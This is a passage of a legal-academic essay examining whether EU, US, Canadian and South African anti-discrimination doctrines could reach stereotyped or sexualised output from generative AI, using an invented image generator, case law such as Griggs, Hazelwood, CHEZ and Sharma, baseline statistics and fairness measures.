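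A private chat is the weakest of the three settings, and Hacker and colleagues themselves call it borderline. Sexual pictures that an adult asks for are not unwanted. If a man receives an unrequested picture of a naked woman and likes it, nobody in the conversation has a complaint, even though the picture may reinforce his view of women. A woman who receives the same picture while planning a dinner might have a claim for sexual harassment, but she would need to overcome the media exclusion and persuade a court that one picture of a stranger violated her own dignity. An association could try to sue on behalf of women in general, much as the lawyers' association sued over the Italian radio remarks, but this would be difficult because the definition of harassment refers to the dignity of "a person".

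### Why most stereotypes escape

Hacker and colleagues apply both doctrines to six kinds of output and reach these results:

| Output | Example | Direct discrimination | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Incitement to hatred against an ethnic group | Yes | Yes |
| Negative speech | "Do not hire" and the name of a group | Generally no | Possible |
| Misclassification | Software labels Black people as gorillas | Disputed | Possible |
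| Harmful stereotypes | "Men are more boring than women" | Generally no | Generally no |
| Inadequate representation | Nearly all chief executives are white men | Generally no | Generally no |
| Non-inclusive language | A masculine word for every customer | Generally no | Generally no |

The classification's "yes" for hate speech as direct discrimination is firmer than the accompanying discussion, where hate speech might qualify if it relates to an actual hiring or selection decision. The classification also has no category for sexualised pictures. Judging by the elements of harassment, a degrading picture of the user belongs near the misclassification category, and a mildly sexualised picture of an imaginary woman belongs in the stereotype category.

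Whether the law treats misclassification as a harm can depend on the jurisdiction. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. Hacker and colleagues think this met the threshold for harassment in Europe, while Xiang finds no legally recognised harm under American anti-discrimination law.

Stereotypes and unbalanced pictures are usually not covered because they are too loosely connected to a decision to count as direct discrimination and not hostile enough to count as harassment. The sentence about boring men denies no man a job or a service, and few men would feel degraded by it. The row of male chief executives may influence who gets hired, but Hacker and colleagues expect that link to be hard to prove and perhaps too weak to count. The experiments on beliefs and hiring support this expectation, since none traced a generated picture to a real employment decision.

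Hacker and colleagues see some justification for this result, because the two requirements filter out trivial complaints and leave room for free speech. Guaranteeing every protected group equal representation in every context would also be impracticable. Even so, they recommend that the EU recognise a wider range of intangible harms, because a group can suffer from repeated misrepresentation without losing any particular opportunity.

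De Caria (2025), in *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU*, similarly concludes that output already prohibited by anti-discrimination law remains prohibited after the EU's AI Act, and that discriminatory content outside anti-discrimination law remains lawful. But in an earlier abstract, de Caria doubts the need for new rules because existing ones may already cover the phenomenon. This is reasonable for hate speech and for a chatbot that screens job applicants. Existing rules mostly do not cover the pictures of the nurse and the chief executive, so in their case it works only as an argument that the law should leave such pictures alone.

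In *Challenges and Implications of Generative AI for Anti-Discrimination Law and Policy*, Towfigh, a German professor of public law, is more pessimistic about the existing law. He argues that it focuses on an affected individual, who can hardly ever prove that the spread of racist stereotypes disadvantaged them personally. He also describes direct discrimination as intentional, which would rule out most claims about generated output. Hacker and colleagues say intent is irrelevant in EU law. *Feryn* supports them, because the Court looked at the statement's likely effect on applicants and did not ask whether the director was hostile to immigrants.

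Towfigh's other main concern is that nobody can trace discriminatory output to its source, because a neural network changes with every operation. This overstates the problem, because using a model does not normally alter it. An auditor can test the same version of a generator thousands of times and count how often it undresses women. A claimant who wants to show that frequency needs the count, not an explanation of which training pictures were responsible. Towfigh's point about the individual is harder to answer, because even a perfect count does not show that the generator put any particular woman at a disadvantage.

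## Disparate impact and indirect discrimination applied to depictions

Towfigh's objection about the individual matters less under disparate impact law in the United States and indirect discrimination law in Europe, because both start from patterns across groups. A claimant does not have to prove intent or point to a hostile remark, and she usually relies on statistics. The tester who found 8 women in 100 pictures already has such statistics.

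### The test in steps

The American doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. When it opened the other departments to them in 1965, it required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer and introduced aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held that, whatever the employer intended, Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the business needs them. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to this judgment and notes that Congress wrote it into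 the statute in 1991.

The European test has much the same parts, though it distributes the burden differently:

| Step | Title VII (US) | EU equality directives |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A particular employment practice | An apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice |
| Affected group | Employees or applicants of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | People who share a protected ground, in the fields that the directive covers |
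| Comparison | A statistical disparity that the practice causes | Whether the group fares worse than others; statistics help but are not essential |
| Disadvantage | A lost job or another adverse effect at work | A "particular disadvantage"; it is enough that the practice would cause one |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity | The defendant shows a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
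| Less discriminatory alternative | The claimant shows one that the employer refuses to adopt | Part of necessity, so the defendant has to show that milder means would not do |

The parcel depot's height rule fits these steps easily. The rule is the practice, women are the group, and the comparison is between the shares of women and men who are tall enough. Each woman below the limit loses a job. The depot might reply that drivers have to reach the pedals, and a claimant could answer that vans with adjustable seats would solve that problem.

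### Can a whole model be one practice?

A diploma requirement is a sentence in a personnel manual. No comparable sentence tells the invented generator to draw men as chief executives.

Hacker and colleagues suggest treating the entire system as the practice. They compare it to a nightclub's decision to use bouncers, which is neutral even if some bouncers turn people away because of their ethnicity. A court could examine the overall effect of that decision, and it could examine a generator's overall output in the same way.

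In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that generative AI has no identifiable practice for the law to address. A court can isolate a diploma requirement or a credit threshold, test its effect and strike it down, but they argue that biased output comes from the model's whole architecture. Training compresses internet material dominated by the majority's culture into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Later adjustments change the model's output but not its underlying defaults. Abiri and Towfigh therefore conclude that there is "no variable to isolate" and no input to remove.

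A claimant who cannot see how a system works may still be able to bring a discrimination claim. The 1991 amendment to Title VII lets a claimant challenge a decision-making process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a Danish company whose pay supplements followed no visible pattern, though its men earned 6.85% more than its women on average. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

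A claimant also does not have to trace the skew to its origin. Duke Power had not created the segregated schools that left many Black men without diplomas, but the Court still held it responsible for requiring diplomas.

Abiri and Towfigh also overstate how inseparable a model's parts are. A provider's choice of reward model is about as easy to isolate as a diploma requirement, and Abdel Magid and colleagues isolated the effect of one reward model, PickScore, on sexualised pictures. Abiri and Towfigh cite Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers as evidence that developers can only override a model's defaults crudely, but the episode also shows that a provider can change who appears by changing an instruction, even if Google did so clumsily.

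I therefore expect the first step to be easier for a claimant than Abiri and Towfigh suggest, at least where one company controls the product.

### Who is the affected group?

Saying that stereotyped pictures disadvantage women leaves open which women, because the word could mean several different sets of people. The women in the pictures are imaginary. Women who use the generator get no worse service than men in one sense, because a woman and a man who both type "a chief executive" draw from the same distribution of pictures. Most women who see the pictures, or who want to run companies in a world full of them, have no dealings with the provider.

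In the United States, the main federal disparate impact claims concern employment, housing and credit. California's Unruh Act is broader but requires intentional discrimination outside disability cases. A claim under these laws by an American woman whose only connection to the generator is having seen its pictures would probably fail.

The words "would put" in the European definition of indirect discrimination help claimants a little. A claimant can rely on a disadvantage that has not yet happened, but must still identify who would suffer it.

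### Eight women compared with what?

Suppose a court accepts women in general as the group. If the baseline share of women is p, a set of n pictures should contain np women on average, and the distance between that and the actual count x, in standard deviations, is

z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

For an even split, n is 100 and p is 0.5, so the expected count is 50 and one standard deviation is 5 pictures. The result is (8 − 50)/5 = −8.4. Other baselines give very different answers:

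| Baseline | Women expected in 100 pictures | Where 8 women falls |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 8.4 standard deviations below |
| EU target for non-executive directors of large listed companies | 40 | 6.5 below |
| American chief executives, small firms included (roughly) | 30 | 4.8 below |
| Fortune 500 chief executives in the mid-2020s (roughly) | 10 | 0.7 below |
| Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018 | 5 | 1.4 above |

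In two 1977 cases, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The tester can show a gap that large with any of the first three baselines, but not with the other two. The last three baselines all describe actual chief executives, so a court that chose "the real workforce" as its baseline would still have to decide whether the prompt refers to the head of Walmart or the owner of a plumbing firm.

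The choice of baseline matters less for the nurse pictures. Women are 87% of American nurses, so 97 women in 100 pictures is about three standard deviations above even the workforce baseline.

Standard deviations have a further weakness in this setting. An employer has a limited number of applicants, but a tester can generate as many pictures as she can pay for. If the share of women stays at 8%, a set of 10,000 pictures is 6.7 standard deviations below a 10% baseline, although the gap is still two percentage points. With enough pictures, a tester could show that even a very small gap is statistically significant, so a court would also need a measure of the gap's size.

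### The four-fifths rule

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a hiring process as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 20 of 50 male applicants and 12 of 50 female applicants, the rates are 40% and 24%. The ratio is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so agencies would generally treat the process as having an adverse impact on women.

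The generator has no selection rates to compare, because no one applied to be in the pictures or was selected for them, so the 8 and the 92 have no denominators. Dividing 8 by 92 gives a very low 0.09, but that compares the numbers of women and men, not their selection rates. An employer who hired 8 women and 92 men could pass with a ratio of 1 if 10 women and 115 men had applied, because it would have hired 80% of each.

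A claimant might use a baseline in place of an applicant pool. With 30 women and 70 men in that imaginary pool, the generator "selected" 27% of the women and 131% of the men. These figures only compare the generator's output with the baseline. They cannot be selection rates, because an employer cannot hire more than 100% of its male applicants.

### Is there a neutral baseline at all?

Abiri and Towfigh make a second, better objection. Anti-discrimination law compares a practice with what a non-discriminatory process would have produced. A court can imagine Duke Power without its diploma requirement, but it is much harder to imagine the generator without the training material behind its depictions of chief executives, because the skew is the model's normal state. Their argument is mainly about minority cultures, but it also applies to depictions of women.

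Parties in employment cases often dispute the baseline, and the choice can decide who wins. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. In a labour market that included the city, 15.4% of teachers were Black, and the district fell more than six standard deviations short of the expected number of Black hires. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which market to use.

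The dispute in *Hazelwood* had a factual answer, at least in principle, because a court could find out where the district would have recruited its teachers. A generated picture of a chief executive does not fill a job, so there is no labour market to compare it with. Hacker and colleagues list four possible standards: equal numbers of each gender, the proportions in society or in the relevant field, a desired quota, and random selection. They do not choose among them, and it is hard to see how a judge could choose using only the statute.

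The missing baseline is a serious problem for claims about who appears in the pictures, but much less so for claims about how they appear. We can assess the revealing clothes by comparing the women with the men in the same pictures, without deciding how many chief executives should be women. If the tester's pictures showed 100 working women and 100 working men, the difference between 30% and 4% is 4.9 standard deviations. Men also provide the comparison for the women whom Chakraborty and colleagues found posing beside the men who did the work.

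### Why disadvantage is the hardest step

A claimant who relies on Hacker and colleagues' bouncer argument gets only as far as this step. She must still show a specific disadvantage that the law recognises, in a field the statute covers. The earlier difficulties could be overcome, because a tester can generate another 10,000 pictures and a bold court can pick a baseline. But neither shows that a woman lost a job, a loan or a service, and the experiments on viewers do not show this either.

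A claimant might have a stronger case as a customer. When 8% of a generator's pictures of chief executives show women, a woman who wants a picture of one of her own sex will need 12.5 attempts on average, while a man will need 1.1. If the company charges for each picture, she pays more than eleven times as much. This can be indirect discrimination even if the generator has no information about her sex, provided that women want pictures of women more often than men do. Because the complaint is about how well a service works, it might also fall outside the EU's exclusion for media content.

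The company's obvious answer is that the claimant can type "a woman chief executive". A court would probably consider one extra word too trivial to count. The revealing clothes are harder to avoid by rewording the prompt. Someone who needs ten pictures of women at work in ordinary clothes has to generate about 14, compared with 10 or 11 for men. That is a real but small burden, and the claimant would need evidence that it falls mainly on women.

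Stigma might also count as a legal disadvantage. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, instead of at the usual 1.7 metres. The Court called the practice offensive and stigmatising. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma herself to rely on the Racial Equality Directive, because she suffered alongside her neighbours. But the residents also couldn't read their meters, so they suffered a loss of service as well as stigma. Hacker and colleagues leave open whether stigma from repeated misclassification could count as a legal disadvantage without such a loss. If it could, the same reasoning might extend to stereotyped images generated by AI.

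### Justification and alternatives

A provider that reached this stage would need a legitimate aim. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a German employer that asks for flawless German. A law firm can probably justify this requirement for lawyers who draft official documents, but a company probably can't if the job doesn't call for flawless German.

The most plausible aim to offer in justification would be reflecting the actual workforce. That aim might justify the pictures of chief executives if the prompt refers to the heads of very large companies. It is a weak justification for the pictures of nurses, because they exaggerate the workforce's actual makeup. It is hard to name any aim that would justify the clothes, because the users asked for people at work.

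The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that an American employer with a good business reason for using a hiring tool must still give it up if a less discriminatory one would meet the same objective. Providers can often compare several versions of a model, so alternatives should be easy to find. Deciding which version discriminates less again requires choosing a baseline, as it did when Gupta and Brown compared versions of Stable Diffusion.

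In a claim about sexualised pictures, the claimant could point to reward models that increased explicit content less than PickScore did. But a provider could also remove the disparity by showing 30% of the working men in revealing clothes, a solution she might not like.

### Tests of bias and tests of law

Zollo and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to a mismatch between what researchers measure and what the law requires. When an older kind of AI system approves or rejects loan applications, an auditor can compare approval rates for women and men, and a court can use the same numbers. Generated text or pictures usually do not correspond to any decision, so auditors measure something else, such as word associations or the proportion of women depicted, and hope it is related to discrimination.

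In one case study, a system could satisfy a common fairness criterion, equal performance across groups, and still lead to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic than white job candidates. The other case studies concern attack-style tests whose results vary with the method, models that behave differently in long conversations, and users who change a model's settings after testing.

Because of this variability, a company can easily find a test that it passes, deliberately or not. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking" (short for discrimination hacking). For example, the provider of the invented generator could report only whether 20 pictures include at least one woman.

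Zollo and colleagues conclude that better testing methods have to come before policy. This makes sense for a model that summarises résumés, because a recruiter eventually accepts or rejects each applicant and an auditor can check whether the test predicted that decision. Better testing would not help much with generated pictures of a nurse or a chief executive. Even a perfectly realistic test would show only what the model depicts, and a claimant would still have to show who lost what as a result.

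### The Dutch ruling on Meta's job advertisements

The closest decided matter concerns who sees job ads. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed real job ads on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and recorded who saw them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher. Meta did not let advertisers target these ads by gender, but its algorithm had learned from what users clicked on.

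On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender, following a complaint by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, set out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that showing job ads to users was a service under Dutch equality law, that the research behind the complaint created a presumption of discrimination, and that Meta failed to rebut it. It also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it.

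The ruling is not binding, but Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that experts think a court would have to consider it if the case went further. France's rights watchdog reached a similar finding in October 2025, which Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

Some of this would help the tester, because the Institute accepted an outside audit as evidence and did not require the complainants to explain how the algorithm worked. That counts against Abiri and Towfigh's claim that the law needs a discrete criterion.

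But every step of the analysis that fails for the chief executives works for the ads for mechanics. The affected people are real Facebook users, and the natural baseline is the users who could have seen the ad. If half of them were women, a woman's chance of seeing a mechanic's job was about a tenth of a man's (9.1/90.9). Unlike the ratio for the chief executives, this one has proper denominators. A woman who never sees the vacancy also can't apply for it, whereas a generated picture of a male mechanic may discourage her but doesn't hide the job.

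The ruling would apply most naturally to a careers chatbot that suggested engineering to men and teaching to women. It would be harder to use against a chatbot that wrote about male engineers regardless of the user's sex.

### The American retreat

While the Dutch and French bodies were extending indirect discrimination to algorithms, the US government was abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact claims (Executive Order 14281). In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

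The largest step came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applied them. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, had asked for the department's view. The office argued that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to take race into account. It said the doctrine should cover only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

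*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three changes that the DOJ opinion proposes. An employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A claimant would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. Any alternative the claimant offered would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

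*Griggs* would probably be decided differently under this test. Duke Power said that requiring diplomas and test scores would improve the general quality of its workforce, which sounds rational enough, and the gap in diplomas came from the state's schools. A company that used a skewed generator could similarly argue that the tool is convenient and that the skew comes from the internet.

The Transportation Department followed in June by dropping part of its disparate impact rules, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports the same change for schools in July. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. This may matter most for AI companies, because the commission's consumer protection powers extend beyond jobs, housing and credit. The Uniform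 Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, may be next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

The statute remains in force despite these changes. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion is not a court judgment and binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. A woman who loses a promotion because her employer relied on stereotyped AI-written reviews can still sue, but she will probably have to pay for her own lawyer and statistician. The federal retreat changes very little for someone who objects only to the pictures of chief executives, because American disparate impact law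 already offered her almost nothing.

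## Substantive equality tests applied to depictions

Disparate impact law covers unequal results even when treatment is equal, but a claimant still has to show that someone lost a job, a loan or a service. Substantive equality also covers stigma and stereotyping, so it seems better suited to the pictures of the nurse and the chief executive. Judges in Canada and South Africa have interpreted their countries' constitutional equality rights as rights to substantive equality. How far this helps a claimant depends on which account of substantive equality the court follows, what proof it requires and whether the defendant is a government.

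### Fredman's four dimensions

In *Substantive equality revisited*, Fredman (2016) proposes four aims for equality law, arguing that no single idea, such as equal results, equal opportunity or dignity, captures the right to equality. The law should reduce the disadvantage that a group suffers; counter stigma, stereotypes, prejudice and violence; give excluded people a voice and a part in social life; and make room for difference by changing social structures. She does not rank these aims, and she offers them as a framework for evaluating laws and practices, not as a definition.

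The first aim mainly concerns socio-economic disadvantage, such as low pay. It is asymmetric, meaning that a court looks at what happens to the disadvantaged group, not at whether both groups were treated the same. Fredman illustrates the difference with *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court found no breach of equality, because the city had treated Black and white residents identically. The first aim would also rule out closing the invented generator's clothing gap by showing the men in less clothing. Beyond that, it adds little, because the evidence linking pictures to pay or jobs is thin.

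The second aim fits the pictures best. Fredman bases it on recognition, the idea that people's sense of themselves depends partly on how others see them. She argues that people can suffer stigma whatever their economic position, so a rich woman who runs a company has as much reason to object to the 92 men as a poor woman does.

Men might object to the nurse pictures too. *Hugo* (1997), a South African case that Fredman discusses, arose after President Mandela pardoned imprisoned mothers of young children but not fathers. A father who was his children's only carer sued and lost. Justice Kriegler, dissenting, thought treating women as natural carers tends to "cramp and stunt" both sexes. On his reasoning, a generator that draws 97 female nurses also limits what men can imagine themselves doing.

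The third aim covers political voice and taking part in community life. The provider alone decides what a chief executive looks like in the pictures, although the pictures do not stop anyone from voting. Suresh and Guttag's proposal to let affected people help choose the baseline would serve this aim.

The fourth aim distinguishes changing a norm from making exceptions to it. Fredman cites a criticism by Shelagh Day and Gwen Brodsky, two Canadian equality advocates, that people who consider themselves normal can keep designing institutions for themselves as long as they accommodate anyone who complains. The generator works similarly. It depicts a chief executive as a man by default, but a user can get a woman by typing "a woman chief executive". Under the fourth aim, the need for the extra word is part of the problem, though a court applying indirect discrimination law would probably dismiss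 it as trivial.

Fredman also answers the objection that changing a structure is too burdensome. She argues that someone bears a burden in any case, and without legal intervention it is usually the disadvantaged group. She would place the burden on whoever can bring about the change. For the generator, that is the provider, because it can change the default once, while users would have to correct it every time.

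These aims can conflict. Suppose a newspaper needs a picture for an article about how few women sit on company boards. Showing equal numbers of men and women would avoid the stereotype but hide the disadvantage the article is about. Fredman would look for a compromise that takes account of all four aims, such as different defaults for different uses. A provider could follow that advice more easily than a judge, who has to decide whether a particular default violated somebody's rights.

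### MacKinnon on hierarchy

Catharine MacKinnon, an American legal scholar whose work shaped sexual harassment law, replied to Fredman in the same journal. In her theory, hierarchy is the core of inequality. MacKinnon (2020), in *Equality*, points out that men are just as different from women as women are from men, yet only women are treated as lesser for it. A hierarchy counts for her if it is systemic, cumulative and structural. Under the test in her *Three Crises* (2025), a court would decide whether a practice helps to "reinforce, reproduce, or promote group-based hierarchy". She objects to writers who treat substantive equality as another name for disparate impact. In her view, disadvantage and stigma are effects of hierarchy, so listing them leaves out what connects them.

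Fredman answers that one principle is not enough. Her idea of disadvantage already includes domination, by which she means power structures that constrain people even if nobody intends it. In *Reimagining power relations* (Fredman 2017), published after the exchange, she kept all four aims and gave a practical reason. Group status and economic position do not always match, and an affirmative action scheme can help the best-off members of a disadvantaged group. India responds by excluding this "creamy layer" from reserved places. A court cannot choose between two disadvantaged people just by knowing that one group ranks above another.

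The same problem could arise with a generator if its provider raised the share of female chief executives to 50% by adding only white women. This would weaken one hierarchy, but characters named Maria in Shieh and colleagues' workplace stories would still mostly be subordinates. MacKinnon also treats sex inequality as bound up with race and class, so she would probably notice this too. The two scholars disagree more about how to organise the analysis than about which cases are unjust.

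MacKinnon's account nevertheless connects the 8 female chief executives with the 97 female nurses in the running example, because together they show men leading and women assisting. It also helps set aside trivial complaints. "Men are more boring than women" is a stereotype, but no social hierarchy places men below women for being dull. For the same reason, MacKinnon would give less weight than Kriegler to the shortage of male nurses.

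On her account, the revealing clothes matter most, because she regards sexuality imposed by the powerful as the substance of sex inequality. She also built this view into a proposed law against pornography. By that standard, the gap between 30% and 4% is a central example of inequality, not a question of taste.

MacKinnon's test is too easy to meet, since even a single photograph of a man behind a large desk arguably reproduces a hierarchy. She replies that courts can assess hierarchies on concrete evidence. There is plenty of evidence that men hold most top jobs, but far less that a particular generator helps to keep them there.

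### Measures that preserve inequality

On either account, accurately copying the workforce does not make a generator fair. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, makes a related argument about automated decisions. It divides 20 statistical measures of fairness into those that preserve existing bias and those that can transform it. A measure is bias preserving if a system that perfectly reproduces past decisions will always pass it.

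Suppose that an employer used to hire 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. Let Y be the employer's past decision about an applicant, Ŷ the system's decision and A the applicant's sex. One common measure, equalised odds, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 0 and y = 1.

If the system copies every past decision, both sides equal 1 for the people whom the employer hired and 0 for those it rejected. The system passes, although it still hires men at twice the rate of women. Demographic parity leaves out the past decisions:

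P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).

The same system fails this measure, because 20% does not equal 40%.

Wachter and her co-authors found that most of the 20 measures were bias preserving. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so an organisation that uses such a measure to make decisions about people may have to justify the inequality that the measure preserves. They recommend bias-transforming measures instead.

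The distinction also applies to audits of pictures. Gupta and Brown's comparison with the American workforce is bias preserving, because a generator that copies the workforce exactly gets a perfect score, but their comparison with an even split is not. The legal argument applies less well to pictures, because it concerns decisions about individuals. The aims of EU law are also more mixed than the argument suggests. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were under-represented. A court is therefore unlikely to infer from the law's general aims that a provider must depart from workforce figures.

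Both kinds of measure also miss part of the problem. Suppose a provider gets its generator to show women in 50 of 100 pictures of chief executives, but the women pose beside their desks while the men work at theirs. The generator passes a test based on shares. Kong explains the remaining problem using the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's distinction between hierarchies of esteem (whom people honour), standing (whose interests count) and domination (who holds unaccountable power over whom). The posing women rank lower in esteem, however many there are. Like MacKinnon, Anderson limits her concern to lasting, systematic inequalities, so one person's prejudice against people with green eyes would not qualify.

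### Stereotyping under the Canadian Charter

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, guarantees equality "without discrimination" on grounds such as sex. The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted it in *Andrews* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British citizen living permanently in Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except Canadian citizenship. The Court ruled in his favour and rejected the idea that equality means treating people in similar situations the same way. As Advocates for the Rule of Law's *In Defence of Substantive Equality* notes, the judges recognised that different treatment does not always produce inequality and that identical treatment sometimes does. Under *Andrews*, discrimination meant a distinction based on a personal characteristic that imposed a burden or withheld a benefit, and a claimant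 did not need to prove a stereotype.

The test became harder to meet in 1999, when the Court made human dignity central to it. Louise Gosselin lost her case against Quebec under this harder test three years later. The province had paid welfare recipients under 30 far less than older people unless they joined a work or education programme, and there were too few places for everyone. The majority rejected her claim because it did not think the lower payments showed that the province valued young people less.

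In *Kapp* (2008), a case about a fishing licence reserved for Indigenous communities, the Court admitted that dignity had become "an additional burden on equality claimants". It replaced the dignity test with two questions: whether the law drew a distinction on a protected ground, and whether that distinction created a disadvantage "by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping". Read literally, the second question required claimants to show prejudice or stereotyping.

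The judges disagreed about that reading in *Quebec v. A* (2013). Quebec law gave unmarried partners no right to support or a share of property when they separated. Four judges found no breach of section 15, because the law did not express or perpetuate prejudice or a stereotype. The other five found a breach, and Justice Abella wrote that claimants do not have to prove that a law promotes prejudiced attitudes. The law survived because one of those five considered the breach justified. Abella's view prevailed in *Fraser* (2020). Police officers who shared a job, mostly women with young children, could not buy back full pension rights for that period, although colleagues on unpaid leave could. The Court held that this discriminated by sex and that the claimants did not have to prove stereotyping.

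Stereotyping thus went from a near-requirement to one form of harm among several. The change helped people such as the police officers, who had lost money without anyone insulting them. It did little for someone who has been stereotyped in a picture but has lost nothing, because a claimant must still show a burden or a denied benefit.

### Causation after *Sharma*

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharma* (2022) made discrimination harder to prove. Cheyenne Sharma, a 20-year-old Ojibwa woman facing eviction with her child, brought almost two kilograms of cocaine into Canada because her partner had promised her $20,000. Changes to the criminal law in 2012 prevented her from serving her sentence in the community. She argued that the changes discriminated against Indigenous people, who are greatly over-represented in Canadian prisons.

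Sharma lost by five votes to four. The majority held that a claimant must first show that the law created or contributed to a disproportionate impact on her group. The law need not be the only or main cause, and a court may rely on reasonable inference, but judges should examine scientific evidence of causation carefully. Sharma had no statistics showing that the 2012 changes had raised Indigenous imprisonment relative to that of others, and the group's history of disadvantage was not enough. At the second step, the claimant must show that the law leaves the group worse off. Prejudice and stereotyping are among the factors that may help to show this.

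The dissenting judges thought a law could discriminate without worsening an existing disadvantage. They accused the majority of raising the threshold for claimants, according to York University's *Unsolicited, unnecessary, and contrary to stare decisis*.

This disagreement could decide a case about AI-generated pictures. A generator that repeats a stereotype everyone already sees elsewhere may not make women's position any worse. The claim would then fail under the majority's approach, but not necessarily under the dissent's. The majority's requirement could be hard to meet, since even Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring experiment could not establish that the mostly male pictures had made anything worse.

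In March 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026) on Quebec's exclusion of refugee claimants from subsidised childcare. Justice Karakatsanis, who had written the *Sharma* dissent, wrote the majority opinion. The rule did not mention sex, but the majority found that it had adverse effects based on sex, as York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026) explains. The majority did not change the two-step test. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Supreme Court of Canada rules that excluding refugee claimants from subsidized childcare* sees the judgment as a sign of strong protection against adverse effects.

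*Kanyinda* shows that claimants can still win such cases after *Sharma*, but the government had denied the mothers affordable childcare, a much more concrete loss than a stereotyped picture normally causes.

### The South African test

South Africa's 1996 Constitution also protects substantive equality. In Daily Maverick (2025), the legal scholar Cathi Albertyn recalls that the African National Congress and its allies wanted an equality right strong enough to address discrimination in public and private life.

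The Constitutional Court set out its test in *Harksen v. Lane* (1997), a case about an insolvency law that took control of property belonging to the insolvent person's spouse. A court applying the test goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the law or conduct treats groups differently, and if so, whether the difference has a rational connection to a legitimate government purpose.
2. It decides whether the difference amounts to discrimination. A difference based on a listed ground, such as sex or gender, does so automatically. For any other ground, the claimant has to show that it could impair people's dignity or harm them in a comparably serious way.
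3. It decides whether the discrimination is unfair. For a listed ground, it presumes unfairness, and the other side has to prove the opposite. The judges consider the claimant's position in society, the purpose of the measure, and its effect on the claimant's interests and dignity.
4. It considers whether the government can justify unfair discrimination under the Constitution's general clause on limiting rights.

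Albertyn and Fredman (2015) argue in *Equality beyond dignity* that the Court's emphasis on dignity directs attention to individual self-worth and away from poverty and social structure. That criticism is strongest for people with material losses. But the emphasis on dignity helps a claimant who objects to a picture, because Albertyn and Fredman themselves treat stigma and stereotyping as the harms that dignity captures best. She would probably prefer the South African test to the Canadian one, both for this reason and because the South African test presumes unfairness once she has shown sex discrimination.

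### Governments and private companies

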